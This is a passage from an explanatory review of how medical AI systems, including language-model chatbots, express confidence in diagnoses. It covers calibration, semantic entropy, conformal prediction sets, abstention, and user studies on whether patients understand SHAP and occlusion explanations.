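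Kadavath and colleagues' main results concerned models that had only learned to predict text. The further training that turns such a model into a chatbot makes it less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose by 0.131, and formatting the question as a chat added another 0.027. Kadavath and colleagues found on several tests that adjusting the temperature can correct much of this error, but this requires access to the model's probabilities.

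**Asking the model whether its answer is true** avoids the problem of wording. The model proposes a diagnosis, then rereads the question and diagnosis and answers "True" or "False". Its confidence is the probability of "True", written P(True). Kadavath and colleagues found that the method worked better if the model first saw several of its own alternative answers.

The method is vulnerable to what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. When they presented the same answer as the model's own reply rather than as part of the user's message, confidence was higher by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining. A patient could do this by getting a diagnosis from the chatbot without giving it a hint, then asking in a new conversation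 how likely that diagnosis is to be right.

**Agreement across samples** uses repeated answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure it by meaning instead of wording. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, then calculates the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

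where p is the share of answers in group c. For 20 answers with 13 for melanoma, 5 for a mole and 2 for a keratosis, the entropy is 1.24 bits. If the software counted seven answers of "melanoma" and six of "malignant melanoma" as different diagnoses, it would be 1.88 bits, and the model would seem less certain than it is. A version that *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes weights the groups by the probabilities of their sentences, but counting answers requires only the text.

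Low entropy means that the model answers consistently, which suggests but doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than token-based measures across several kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary mistakes, which change from one answer to the next. Ren and colleagues describe a different failure. For example, a patient reports only a fever, which fits flu, a cold or pneumonia, but the model answers "flu" almost every time because flu is so common in its training data.

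**Verbalised confidence** is the easiest to obtain, since the user just asks for it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities in several commercial chatbots, though results for the open model Llama 2 were mixed. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) supports this for a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It compared both kinds of probability on 915 multiple-choice questions from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases. With reasoning switched off, the stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.184 and 0.670 for the token probabilities.

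The open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern. In chat format, calibration error was much larger with stated percentages than with P(True) for five of the six models, and somewhat larger for the sixth. The test was demanding because each model had to rate all four answers to every question, including the three wrong ones.

### When only the text is available

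A chatbot user can ask for a percentage confidence (verbalised confidence) or repeat the question and count how often each answer comes up. Ren and colleagues found that verbalised confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than the other methods on two of their three sets of cases. On the third, which came from medical licensing exams, it did poorly and agreement across repeated answers did best.

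They also revealed each case gradually, from 1% of the information to 100%. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with its accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three sets. This suggests that a patient can learn something from a rise in confidence after adding a symptom. It doesn't show that the percentages are right, since the correlation could still be high if confidence rose from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

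Using both methods is a sensible precaution. If a chatbot states 95% but names melanoma in only 13 of 20 new conversations, the stated figure is hard to defend. The developer of a medical service can often repeat a question at little cost. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that a reliable estimate needed at least ten samples. For questions with fixed options, even 20 short answers required about as much text as two answers with a stated confidence.

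Neither method checks whether the patient has supplied enough information. Stomach pain and a fever are consistent with food poisoning, appendicitis or a urinary tract infection. Ren and colleagues therefore built MedConf, which looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has written. A language model then turns these marks into a score. In their example, a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the proposed diagnosis of appendicitis scores only 30 out of 100 for confidence because decisive symptoms are missing. MedConf also gives the patient a list of symptoms to check. On one set of cases, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of 27 other methods.

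### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a language model to give better figures. A common approach penalises the squared difference between its confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = (c-y)^2$$

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on one kind of question. If it always states 100%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If it states 70%, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible. The model therefore does best by stating its true success rate.

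Models tend to give the same few confidence figures repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and gets rewards for good ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the pattern persisted throughout this training, even when the rewards penalised poor calibration. A model that rarely tries 40% has little chance to learn when that figure is right. Training models on examples with suitable confidence figures before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods in the study.

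Training can also teach a model to recognise an uncertain diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best unmodified model recognised diagnostic uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy. Models trained on the task reached 59.4–65.8%.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. The models' confidence rose appropriately when they received a relevant source, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

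### GPT-6 Sol and Jev

In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that writes no text. Jev assigns a probability to each option that the user supplies, and TypeSafe AI trained it to make those probabilities match how often the options are correct. GPT-6 Sol stated a probability for every option. Both models were tested on MetaMedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, and PubMedQA, whose questions are about what research abstracts show. The figures for GPT-6 Sol are with medium reasoning.

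| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| PubMedQA | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
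| DiagnosisArena | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| DiagnosisArena | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |

GPT-6 Sol was very accurate, but its stated confidence gave little warning of mistakes on the exam questions. It stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of its 237 wrong answers. When it stated between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41.1% of the time.

On DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol and Jev had similar calibration errors, with no statistically significant difference, but GPT-6 Sol's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. If a clinic accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence, it would accept 71.1% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, and about one in eleven of those would be wrong. It would accept only 17.3% of Jev's, and about one in four of those would be wrong.

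Jev was much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the exam questions, but this did not make it more useful for choosing which answers to trust. Among roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, Jev was right 93.9% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 94.2%. GPT-6 Sol's confidence figures were too high, but it made fewer errors overall and the figures ranked its answers well enough to make up for this.

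Both models usually failed to identify questions that had no answer. The correct choice for 162 of the MetaMedQA questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", but GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of them and Jev for 10.5%. One hundred of these questions were about an organ that does not exist, and GPT-6 Sol chose a specific medical answer for 63. The prompts did not warn the models that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier study that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such warnings raised GPT-4o's rate of correctly choosing this option from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%. A patient can add a similar warning by asking the chatbot to reply "I don't know" if the information is insufficient.

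All these tests listed answer options, which makes the questions easier. The older model o1 answered 61.9% of DiagnosisArena cases correctly with options and 31.1% without.

Asking a language model for a range instead of a percentage does not make its confidence reliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate figures such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give ranges that would contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Widening the ranges with conformal prediction, the technique behind prediction sets, brought most models close to 95%.

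### Confidence about medical images

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models that answer questions about medical images, and all were overconfident. The most accurate, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 65.1% of the time with an average confidence of 95.4%. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor most prompt changes reliably helped.

Platt scaling helped far more, reducing the average calibration error of verbalised confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042 for medium-sized models. But it left the AUROC unchanged (0.710 for Qwen3-VL-8B, for example), because it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. A wrong answer with 95% confidence might fall to 60%, but a right answer that started at 90% would then fall below 60%.

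Changing how answers rank by confidence requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score that compares the model's answers about the original image with its answers about a slightly altered copy, to detect answers that aren't based on the image. This raised the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B's verbalised confidence on open questions from 0.710 to 0.771.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, instead put pressure on the model by warning that it would be punished for confident mistakes and challenging its answer. They also had a second language model revise the first model's confidence. For a medical version of LLaVA, this made the confidence figures less exaggerated, reducing the average calibration error from 0.443 to 0.262. The figures still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC rose only from 0.495 to 0.551.

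In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues trained models to lower their confidence when a black square replaced the image. The table compares their method with SteerConf, which combines answers to several differently worded prompts. Both methods used Google's MedGemma model on the same set of image questions.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.050 | 0.693 |
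| Training by Senoglu and colleagues | 0.184 | 0.926 |

SteerConf had a low calibration error because it kept most figures close to the model's average accuracy, much like the invented model that gives every spot 70%. The trained model's percentages were less accurate but much better at showing which answers to doubt, which would probably be more useful to a patient deciding whether to seek a second opinion.

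### When the patients change

Calibration depends on the patients as well as the model. Suppose a skin cancer model is well calibrated in a specialist clinic, where 20% of the spots are melanomas, and gives one spot an 80% probability of being melanoma. The odds were 1 to 4 before the photograph and are 4 to 1 after it, so the photograph multiplied them by 16. In a general practice where only 2% of spots are melanomas, the odds start at 1 to 49. The same evidence raises them to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%. A model that still displayed 80% would greatly exaggerate the danger, even if melanomas looked the same in both places and so did harmless spots.

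Tests on new sets of questions show similar failures. Senoglu and colleagues trained the model Qwen2-VL with an existing method, ConfTuner. The model's calibration error was 0.068 on questions like those it had trained on, but 0.229 on a harder set and 0.360 on an even harder one. Their own method did better, but its error still ranged from 0.058 to 0.314 with the same model. On the hardest set, where models were right only about 20% of the time, every method's AUROC was close to 0.5.

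A correction can still work when the data change. Byun and colleagues fitted theirs on one set of medical image questions and found that it worked about as well on two others. All three sets consisted largely of similar questions about scans, so this is weaker evidence that a correction would work in a different kind of clinic.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group within a population. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients have light skin and 20% have dark skin, and the model gives all of them a confidence of 80%. If it is right for 90% of the light-skinned patients and 40% of the dark-skinned ones, its overall accuracy matches its 80% confidence, and the usual test finds no error. Dark-skinned patients, however, would see a figure twice as high as it should be. To detect this, the clinic has to test calibration separately for each group, using its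 own patients with confirmed diagnoses. Byun and colleagues needed about 100 to 200 labelled examples to fit their correction, but a clinic with few dark-skinned patients may take a long time to collect that many.

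## Can a set of diagnoses carry a guarantee?

A calibrated model may give a spot a 63% probability of being melanoma, 23% of being a mole and 14% of being a keratosis, but the patient still has to decide which of these to take seriously. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s and 2000s, uses a rule to choose which diagnoses to list. This list, called a prediction set, contains the true diagnosis at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. It gives the patient alternatives, and a longer list indicates that the model is less certain.

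### Building the set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. The developer trains a model and keeps back n cases with known diagnoses. The developer also chooses an error rate α, which is 10% for a 90% target. There are then three steps:

1. Score each held-out case by one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave a real melanoma 70%, the score is 0.30. High scores mark the cases on which the model did badly.
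2. Sort the scores and find the threshold q, using the formula below.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest score}, \qquad C(x)=\{\,y : 1-p(y\mid x)\le q\,\}$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up, and C is the prediction set. With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

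| Spot | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 95% | 4% | 1% | Melanoma |
| The patient above | 63% | 23% | 14% | Melanoma, mole |
| Very doubtful case | 40% | 35% | 25% | Melanoma, mole, keratosis |

A set can also be empty. With a more accurate model, the threshold might be 0.30, and no diagnosis for the patient above would reach the 70% needed to enter the set.

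### Where the guarantee comes from

The method assumes that the held-out cases and the new patient are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no difference to how probable the data are. Random draws from the same group of patients meet this condition. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 held-out scores. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true diagnosis. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give the general result for scores without ties:

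$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The probability in the middle is the coverage, the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the coverage lies between 90% and 91%.

The guarantee holds even when the model is inaccurate, but a less accurate model needs longer lists to reach the same coverage. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open language models on multiple-choice medical questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But with a 90% target and temperature-scaled probabilities, the average set contained between 63% and 89% of the answer options, depending on the model and language. In the worst combination, two thirds of the sets contained every option, so they were certain to include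 the right answer but ruled nothing out.

Developers can shorten the lists by accepting more errors. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, which predicts whether lung cancer patients will respond to treatment, used a target of 80% because 90–95% would have left many more patients with both answers in their set. A list that contains the correct diagnosis can also contain implausible ones. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones, so a patient could worry about a diagnosis that no expert had considered.

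More information about a patient should shrink the set of possible diagnoses. Zhang and Bates show that the average reduction behaves approximately like a standard measure of information, so a developer could compare two medical tests by how many diagnoses each removes from a patient's set on average.

### An average over patients

Conformal prediction's 95% guarantee is an average over many patients and many possible samples of held-out cases. It doesn't support the natural reading that a particular patient's set has a 95% chance of containing the right diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives that reading when it explains a set containing diseases B and D by saying that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability".

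As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients have typical symptoms. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of these patients but only 45% of the other 10, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The chance that a set contains the true diagnosis also varies from patient to patient. If the model's probabilities are right, it is 86% (63% plus 23%) for the patient with the two-diagnosis set and zero for a patient with an empty set.

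Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes call this kind of uncertainty "personalized" or "individualized". One example is *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a paper on multiple sclerosis. Its sets do differ from patient to patient, but the paper verified the error rate only across the whole test set, where it stayed close to the chosen rate after calibration on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

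### Rare diseases

A disease that affects 2% of patients could be missing from every set without breaking the guarantee, as long as the sets included the correct diagnosis for 92% of the other patients. This can easily happen, because models tend to give rare diseases low probabilities. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, point out that rare cases may matter most, such as an aggressive cancer among many benign lesions.

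One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each disease, using only patients who had it. This guarantees coverage for each disease, but it needs enough cases of each. With a 90% target and fewer than nine held-out cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the disease has to be included in every patient's set. If a model covered hundreds of diseases with that few cases, every patient's set would include all of them.

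Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first divides each diagnosis's probability by how common the diagnosis is, so that rare diseases enter the set more easily. In the earlier example, disease B had a probability of 60% after the finding and affected 90% of patients, while disease A had a probability of 30% and affected 7.5%. Dividing gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0.67. The second compromise sets each disease's threshold between the one calculated for that disease and the one shared by all diseases. Neither method guarantees coverage for every disease. With a 90% target, the second guarantees only 80% coverage overall, although it came close to 90% on real data.

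Separate thresholds are practical when there are few categories. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used them on the records of 3,434 Canadians, of whom 83% had Parkinson's disease, 12% were healthy and 5% had atypical parkinsonian or other neurological disorders. About three quarters of the entries were missing for a typical person. When the model was limited to one category per person, it was right 89.3% of the time but identified only 10.3% of the atypical group. The prediction sets included the atypical category for 98.1% of that group.

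The drawback was that the sets contained an average of 1.85 of the three categories, so a typical set ruled out only one. That is still better for patients with an atypical disorder, because the single answer would nearly always have given the wrong category for them.

### Different patients and small samples

Exchangeability fails if a clinic uses the threshold on patients unlike the held-out ones. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated sets on ordinary photographs with a 95% target, then tested them on new photographs severely distorted with blur, frost or snow. The sets grew, and for difficult images the median length rose from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, out of a possible 1,000. Coverage still tended to be only about 80%. Coverage is zero for a disease missing from the model's labels,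 such as vascular dementia in a model that can diagnose only Alzheimer's disease and mild impairment.

The guarantee holds for any number of held-out cases, which makes the method attractive in medicine, where data are scarce, but small samples still cause a problem. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the guarantee is an average over many samples of held-out cases, as if the hospital recalibrated with a fresh sample each time. In practice a hospital calibrates once, so the reliability of the results for all its later patients depends on that one sample.

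The researchers calibrated a model that classifies tissue in images of the colon many times, each time with a different sample of cases. With 10 cases per sample and a 90% target, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the samples produced coverage below 85%. With 200 cases per sample, none did.

A short calculation explains the 19%. With 10 cases, the threshold is the largest of the 10 scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all 10 come from the lowest 85% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.85 to the power of 10, or about 20%. For the 99 cases in the worked example, the same kind of calculation gives about 6%. A hospital that wants a separate threshold for each disease needs a sample of this size for each one.

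### Do the sets help people?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial and published their analysis plan in advance. They gave 450 members of the public, recruited online, one of three tasks each. Participants worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the sets to that of the three-answer lists and told participants the coverage.

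The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Average set size | Sets against no help | Sets against three answers | Model's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
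| Identify the emotion in an online comment | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All six differences were statistically significant, but the sets did not consistently make people faster. They helped most when they contained a single answer, which a list of three never does. In a follow-up with new participants, the researchers lengthened the sets for the emotion task to an average of 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

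This is good evidence that sets are better than fixed-length lists, but weaker evidence for giving sets to patients. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets. The tasks also required only fluent English, so participants could use their own knowledge to choose from a set. Few patients could do that with a set of diagnoses.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues compared sets with lists that displayed the model's probabilities. Its 600 online participants each labelled 16 photographs, most of them distorted. Average accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a set. People did worse with sets than with the top ten on easy distorted images (79.5% against 85.7%), but better on hard ones. Where the sets were longest, averaging 91 labels, people did just as well with no help. When people using sets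 mislabelled undistorted images, the set still contained the right label 60% of the time.

A later trial found that sets can help with some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 people for three new tasks, including naming the occupation of a person in a photograph. In that task, the model was most accurate for photographs of younger people. Ordinary sets raised participants' odds of being right by 34% for younger people and 8% for older ones. The researchers then gave each age group its own threshold, so that coverage was about equal. This widened the gap. The odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older ones, though the fall was not statistically significant.

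The likely reason is that equal coverage requires longer sets for the group on which the model does worse, and longer sets are less helpful. The researchers recommend making set sizes equal instead. That advice is harder to follow in medicine, because shorter sets for dark-skinned patients might be easier to use but would omit the true diagnosis more often.

### Choosing from the set

Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set doesn't tell its user how to choose from it. A user who knows how bad each mistake would be can decide directly from a probability, but a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. A patient who sees "melanoma or mole" may think the two are equally likely, when the model's probabilities were 63% and 23%.

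Suppose two patients both get the set "cancer or harmless lump". The model gives cancer a probability of 63% for the first and 23% for the second. An unnecessary operation counts as a harm of 10, and leaving a cancer untreated as a harm of 20.

| Cancer probability | Expected harm of operating | Expected harm of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3.7 | 12.6 | Operate |
| 23% | 7.7 | 4.6 | Wait |

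The two patients need opposite choices, but their sets are identical. One rule that uses only the set is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest possible loss is 10 from operating and 20 from waiting, so both patients would have the operation. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best strategy for someone who wants to limit the worst case and knows only the set and its coverage. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) continues this work by deriving the best decision rule and the best sets for it together. Guarding so heavily against the worst case may suit a choice about a cheap test, but it would lead to many needless operations.

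People use sets in other ways too. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial decided on a label first and checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only what was in it. Hullman and colleagues describe an interview study in which doctors used sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. This seems a sound use if the set reliably includes such a condition whenever the patient has it.

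The simplest answer to the critique is to print calibrated probabilities beside the diagnoses. This restores the information lost by reporting only a set, although the set's guarantee doesn't cover the probabilities. They also can't reflect anything the patient knows but the model wasn't given, such as a family history missing from the record.

### When a language model should decline to answer

A long set is a reason to withhold a diagnosis. A developer could have a medical chatbot answer only when its set contains one diagnosis, and otherwise ask for more information or refer the patient to a doctor.

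*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) studied this idea with medical exam questions. The researchers built sets from the probabilities that language models gave to the lettered options, with a 90% target. Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy and more frequent abstention, so set size is a usable warning sign. The researchers then altered the questions by adding an option to abstain and by deleting details needed for the right answer.

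Adding the option generally increased set size and abstention much more than deleting the details did. This is worrying because missing details should increase a model's uncertainty, and patients often leave things out. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The method also needs the models' probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for its reasoning models. It needs a fixed list of options too, which a patient's open question doesn't have.

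Declining to answer can prevent many errors. Mariya had the model Qwen2.5-7B answer only the fifth of the English questions on which it was most confident and leave the rest unanswered, and its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. This test measured confidence by the gap between the two most likely options instead of by set size.

The 90% guarantee holds across all patients, but not necessarily among those who get a single diagnosis. Suppose 40 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis and the other 60 get longer sets that all contain the correct one. The 10 errors that the guarantee allows could then all fall among the 40, and a quarter of the single diagnoses would be wrong. A developer can check for this by measuring coverage separately for each set size. In Zhang and colleagues' data on undistorted photographs, sets with at most one label had 96.1% coverage, above the 95% target.

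## What do non-specialists understand of these explanations?

Patients can misread a correct prediction set, SHAP chart or confidence figure and be misled by it. They may not notice, because people can feel that they understand an explanation without knowing what it means. Studies therefore need to measure felt and actual understanding separately. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they trust the system at the right times, or how well they believe they understand it.

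Researchers use ratings to measure how well people feel they understand an explanation. A common questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, covers eight qualities of an explanation, including comprehension, completeness and trust. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to ten beginners and ten experts in machine learning who had tried SHAP and two other methods. The beginners tended to rate the explanations higher, though the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.082). The experts were more critical of missing detail, which beginners may not have known to look for.

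Testing understanding requires questions with right answers, and some of these questions are much harder than others. For example, most people can find the longest bar in a chart, but fewer can explain what its length measures.

### Finding the top feature without knowing what its number means

The QCancer study by Rago and colleagues used both kinds of measure. Its participants were 94 members of the public recruited online and 69 medical students at UK universities. Each participant read descriptions of four fictitious patients like Joyce Acorn, along with a risk estimate and an explanation for each patient. Two explanations were SHAP charts. The other two used occlusion, which half the participants saw as charts and half as lists of sentences.

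Participants named the most important feature, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it. On the next page, they chose one of four meanings for the percentages:

- the change in predicted risk if the feature went back to its baseline value (correct for occlusion)
- a representative importance, based on different combinations of the other features' values (correct for SHAP)
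- the feature's share of the predicted risk
- the average risk that the model predicts for all patients with that value

The last two rows of the table convert the researchers' estimated odds into approximate percentages. Guessing would give 25%.

| Measure | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding of SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Felt understanding of occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
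| Felt understanding of occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Chose the correct meaning for SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the correct meaning for occlusion | 24% | 39% |

The public felt they understood the text significantly better than either the SHAP or the occlusion chart, and rated the two charts about equally. This suggests that the format mattered more to them than the simpler calculation behind occlusion. The students also found the text clearer than the SHAP chart, but rated the occlusion chart as highly as the text.

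Only the students chose the correct meaning reliably more often than chance, and only for occlusion. However, 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the top feature for at least three of their four explanations.

Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. One of the wrong options, the feature's share of the predicted risk, is a reasonable everyday description of SHAP, which divides up the risk, so someone who chose it may have understood the SHAP chart fairly well. Choosing it for occlusion is a serious mistake, because Joyce's six "shares" would add up to more than three times her risk.

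The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the occlusion text more than the SHAP chart, by 0.46 points (p = 0.009), while the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart, by 0.57 points (p = 0.035). These figures come from the study's regressions. The printed averages are less reliable here, because the students' average for SHAP charts contradicts the paper's statement that they trusted those charts least. Even the significant differences were only about half a point on a 0–10 scale. How well people say they understand an explanation may also have little to do with how much it influences them. Rago and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between the two.

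### Words, charts or both?

Lay users in a study by Szymanski and colleagues preferred visual explanations but often misinterpreted them, according to Rago and colleagues. A developer who asks users which format they prefer could therefore choose the one those users understand less well.

People's preferences also didn't match their accuracy in the photograph study by Prabhakaran and colleagues. They preferred MorphoSHAP but were at least as accurate with Grad-CAM. They answered fastest with MorphoSHAP, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image, which may have contributed to their sense that it was clear.

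Adding words to a chart seems to help people understand it, at least judging by their ratings. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate how understandable explanations of a liver disease prediction were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with ChatGPT's general explanation | 2.64 | 3.9 |
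| Chart with an explanation that used added medical context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The added context included what each feature meant and who the reader was, so ChatGPT could explain, for example, that AST is an enzyme found in the liver and muscles. Some participants also valued reading the text in their own language. Even so, the laypeople's highest average was only slightly above the middle of the scale. The sample was tiny, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone understood the charts.

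Written explanations alone did poorly in an experiment reported in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021). In it, 113 students played patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated AI, MediBot, over six simulated weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, a likely explanation, but the treatment failed and it eventually diagnosed coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten. One group received no explanations, and the others received written reasons, either alone, with charts or with examples of similar patients.

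The format mattered mainly in the middle two weeks, when the treatment wasn't working. During those weeks, participants rated text combined with charts or examples higher than text alone for satisfaction, completeness and perceived accuracy. Text alone was no better than no explanation on most measures. By the end, when MediBot had found the right diagnosis, all groups were about equally satisfied.

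MediBot's results don't necessarily contradict QCancer's, because QCancer's text was a short list of the same numbers as the chart, whereas MediBot's was a written argument that the charts supplemented. Together, the studies reasonably support combining a simple chart with words. The evidence that this makes people feel better informed is stronger than the evidence that they read the chart correctly.

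### Prior knowledge and a changing diagnosis

In an earlier experiment with 80 students, Alam and Mueller compared two ways to prepare a patient for a changed diagnosis. One group began with a tutorial warning that MediBot tries the most likely diagnosis first and may have to revise it. Another received a weekly chart showing how likely each disease was, with a short explanation. The weekly explanations largely prevented the drop in satisfaction when the diagnosis changed, but the tutorial did not.

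Both groups later agreed more strongly than the group without explanations that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. The paper concludes that the tutorial gave a better overall understanding than the weekly explanations, but it found no significant difference between the two. Participants also rated their own understanding and were not tested on it. The weekly explanations helped most when MediBot's diagnosis was wrong. That diagnosis was sensible given the information MediBot had, but explanations might also keep patients satisfied with a system that is simply inaccurate.

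A patient's existing knowledge may matter more than the type of explanation. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* reports an experiment in which 750 people in the UK watched a three-minute video of a symptom-checking chatbot. It diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent attention. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

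- **Supporting evidence:** the chatbot named the main symptoms behind the diagnosis.
- **Other patients:** it stated that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis.
- **Counterfactual:** for arteritis, it told the patient that without the pain in the scalp and jaw, its suggestion would have been migraine.
- **No explanation:** it gave only the diagnosis and the information about the disease that every version included.

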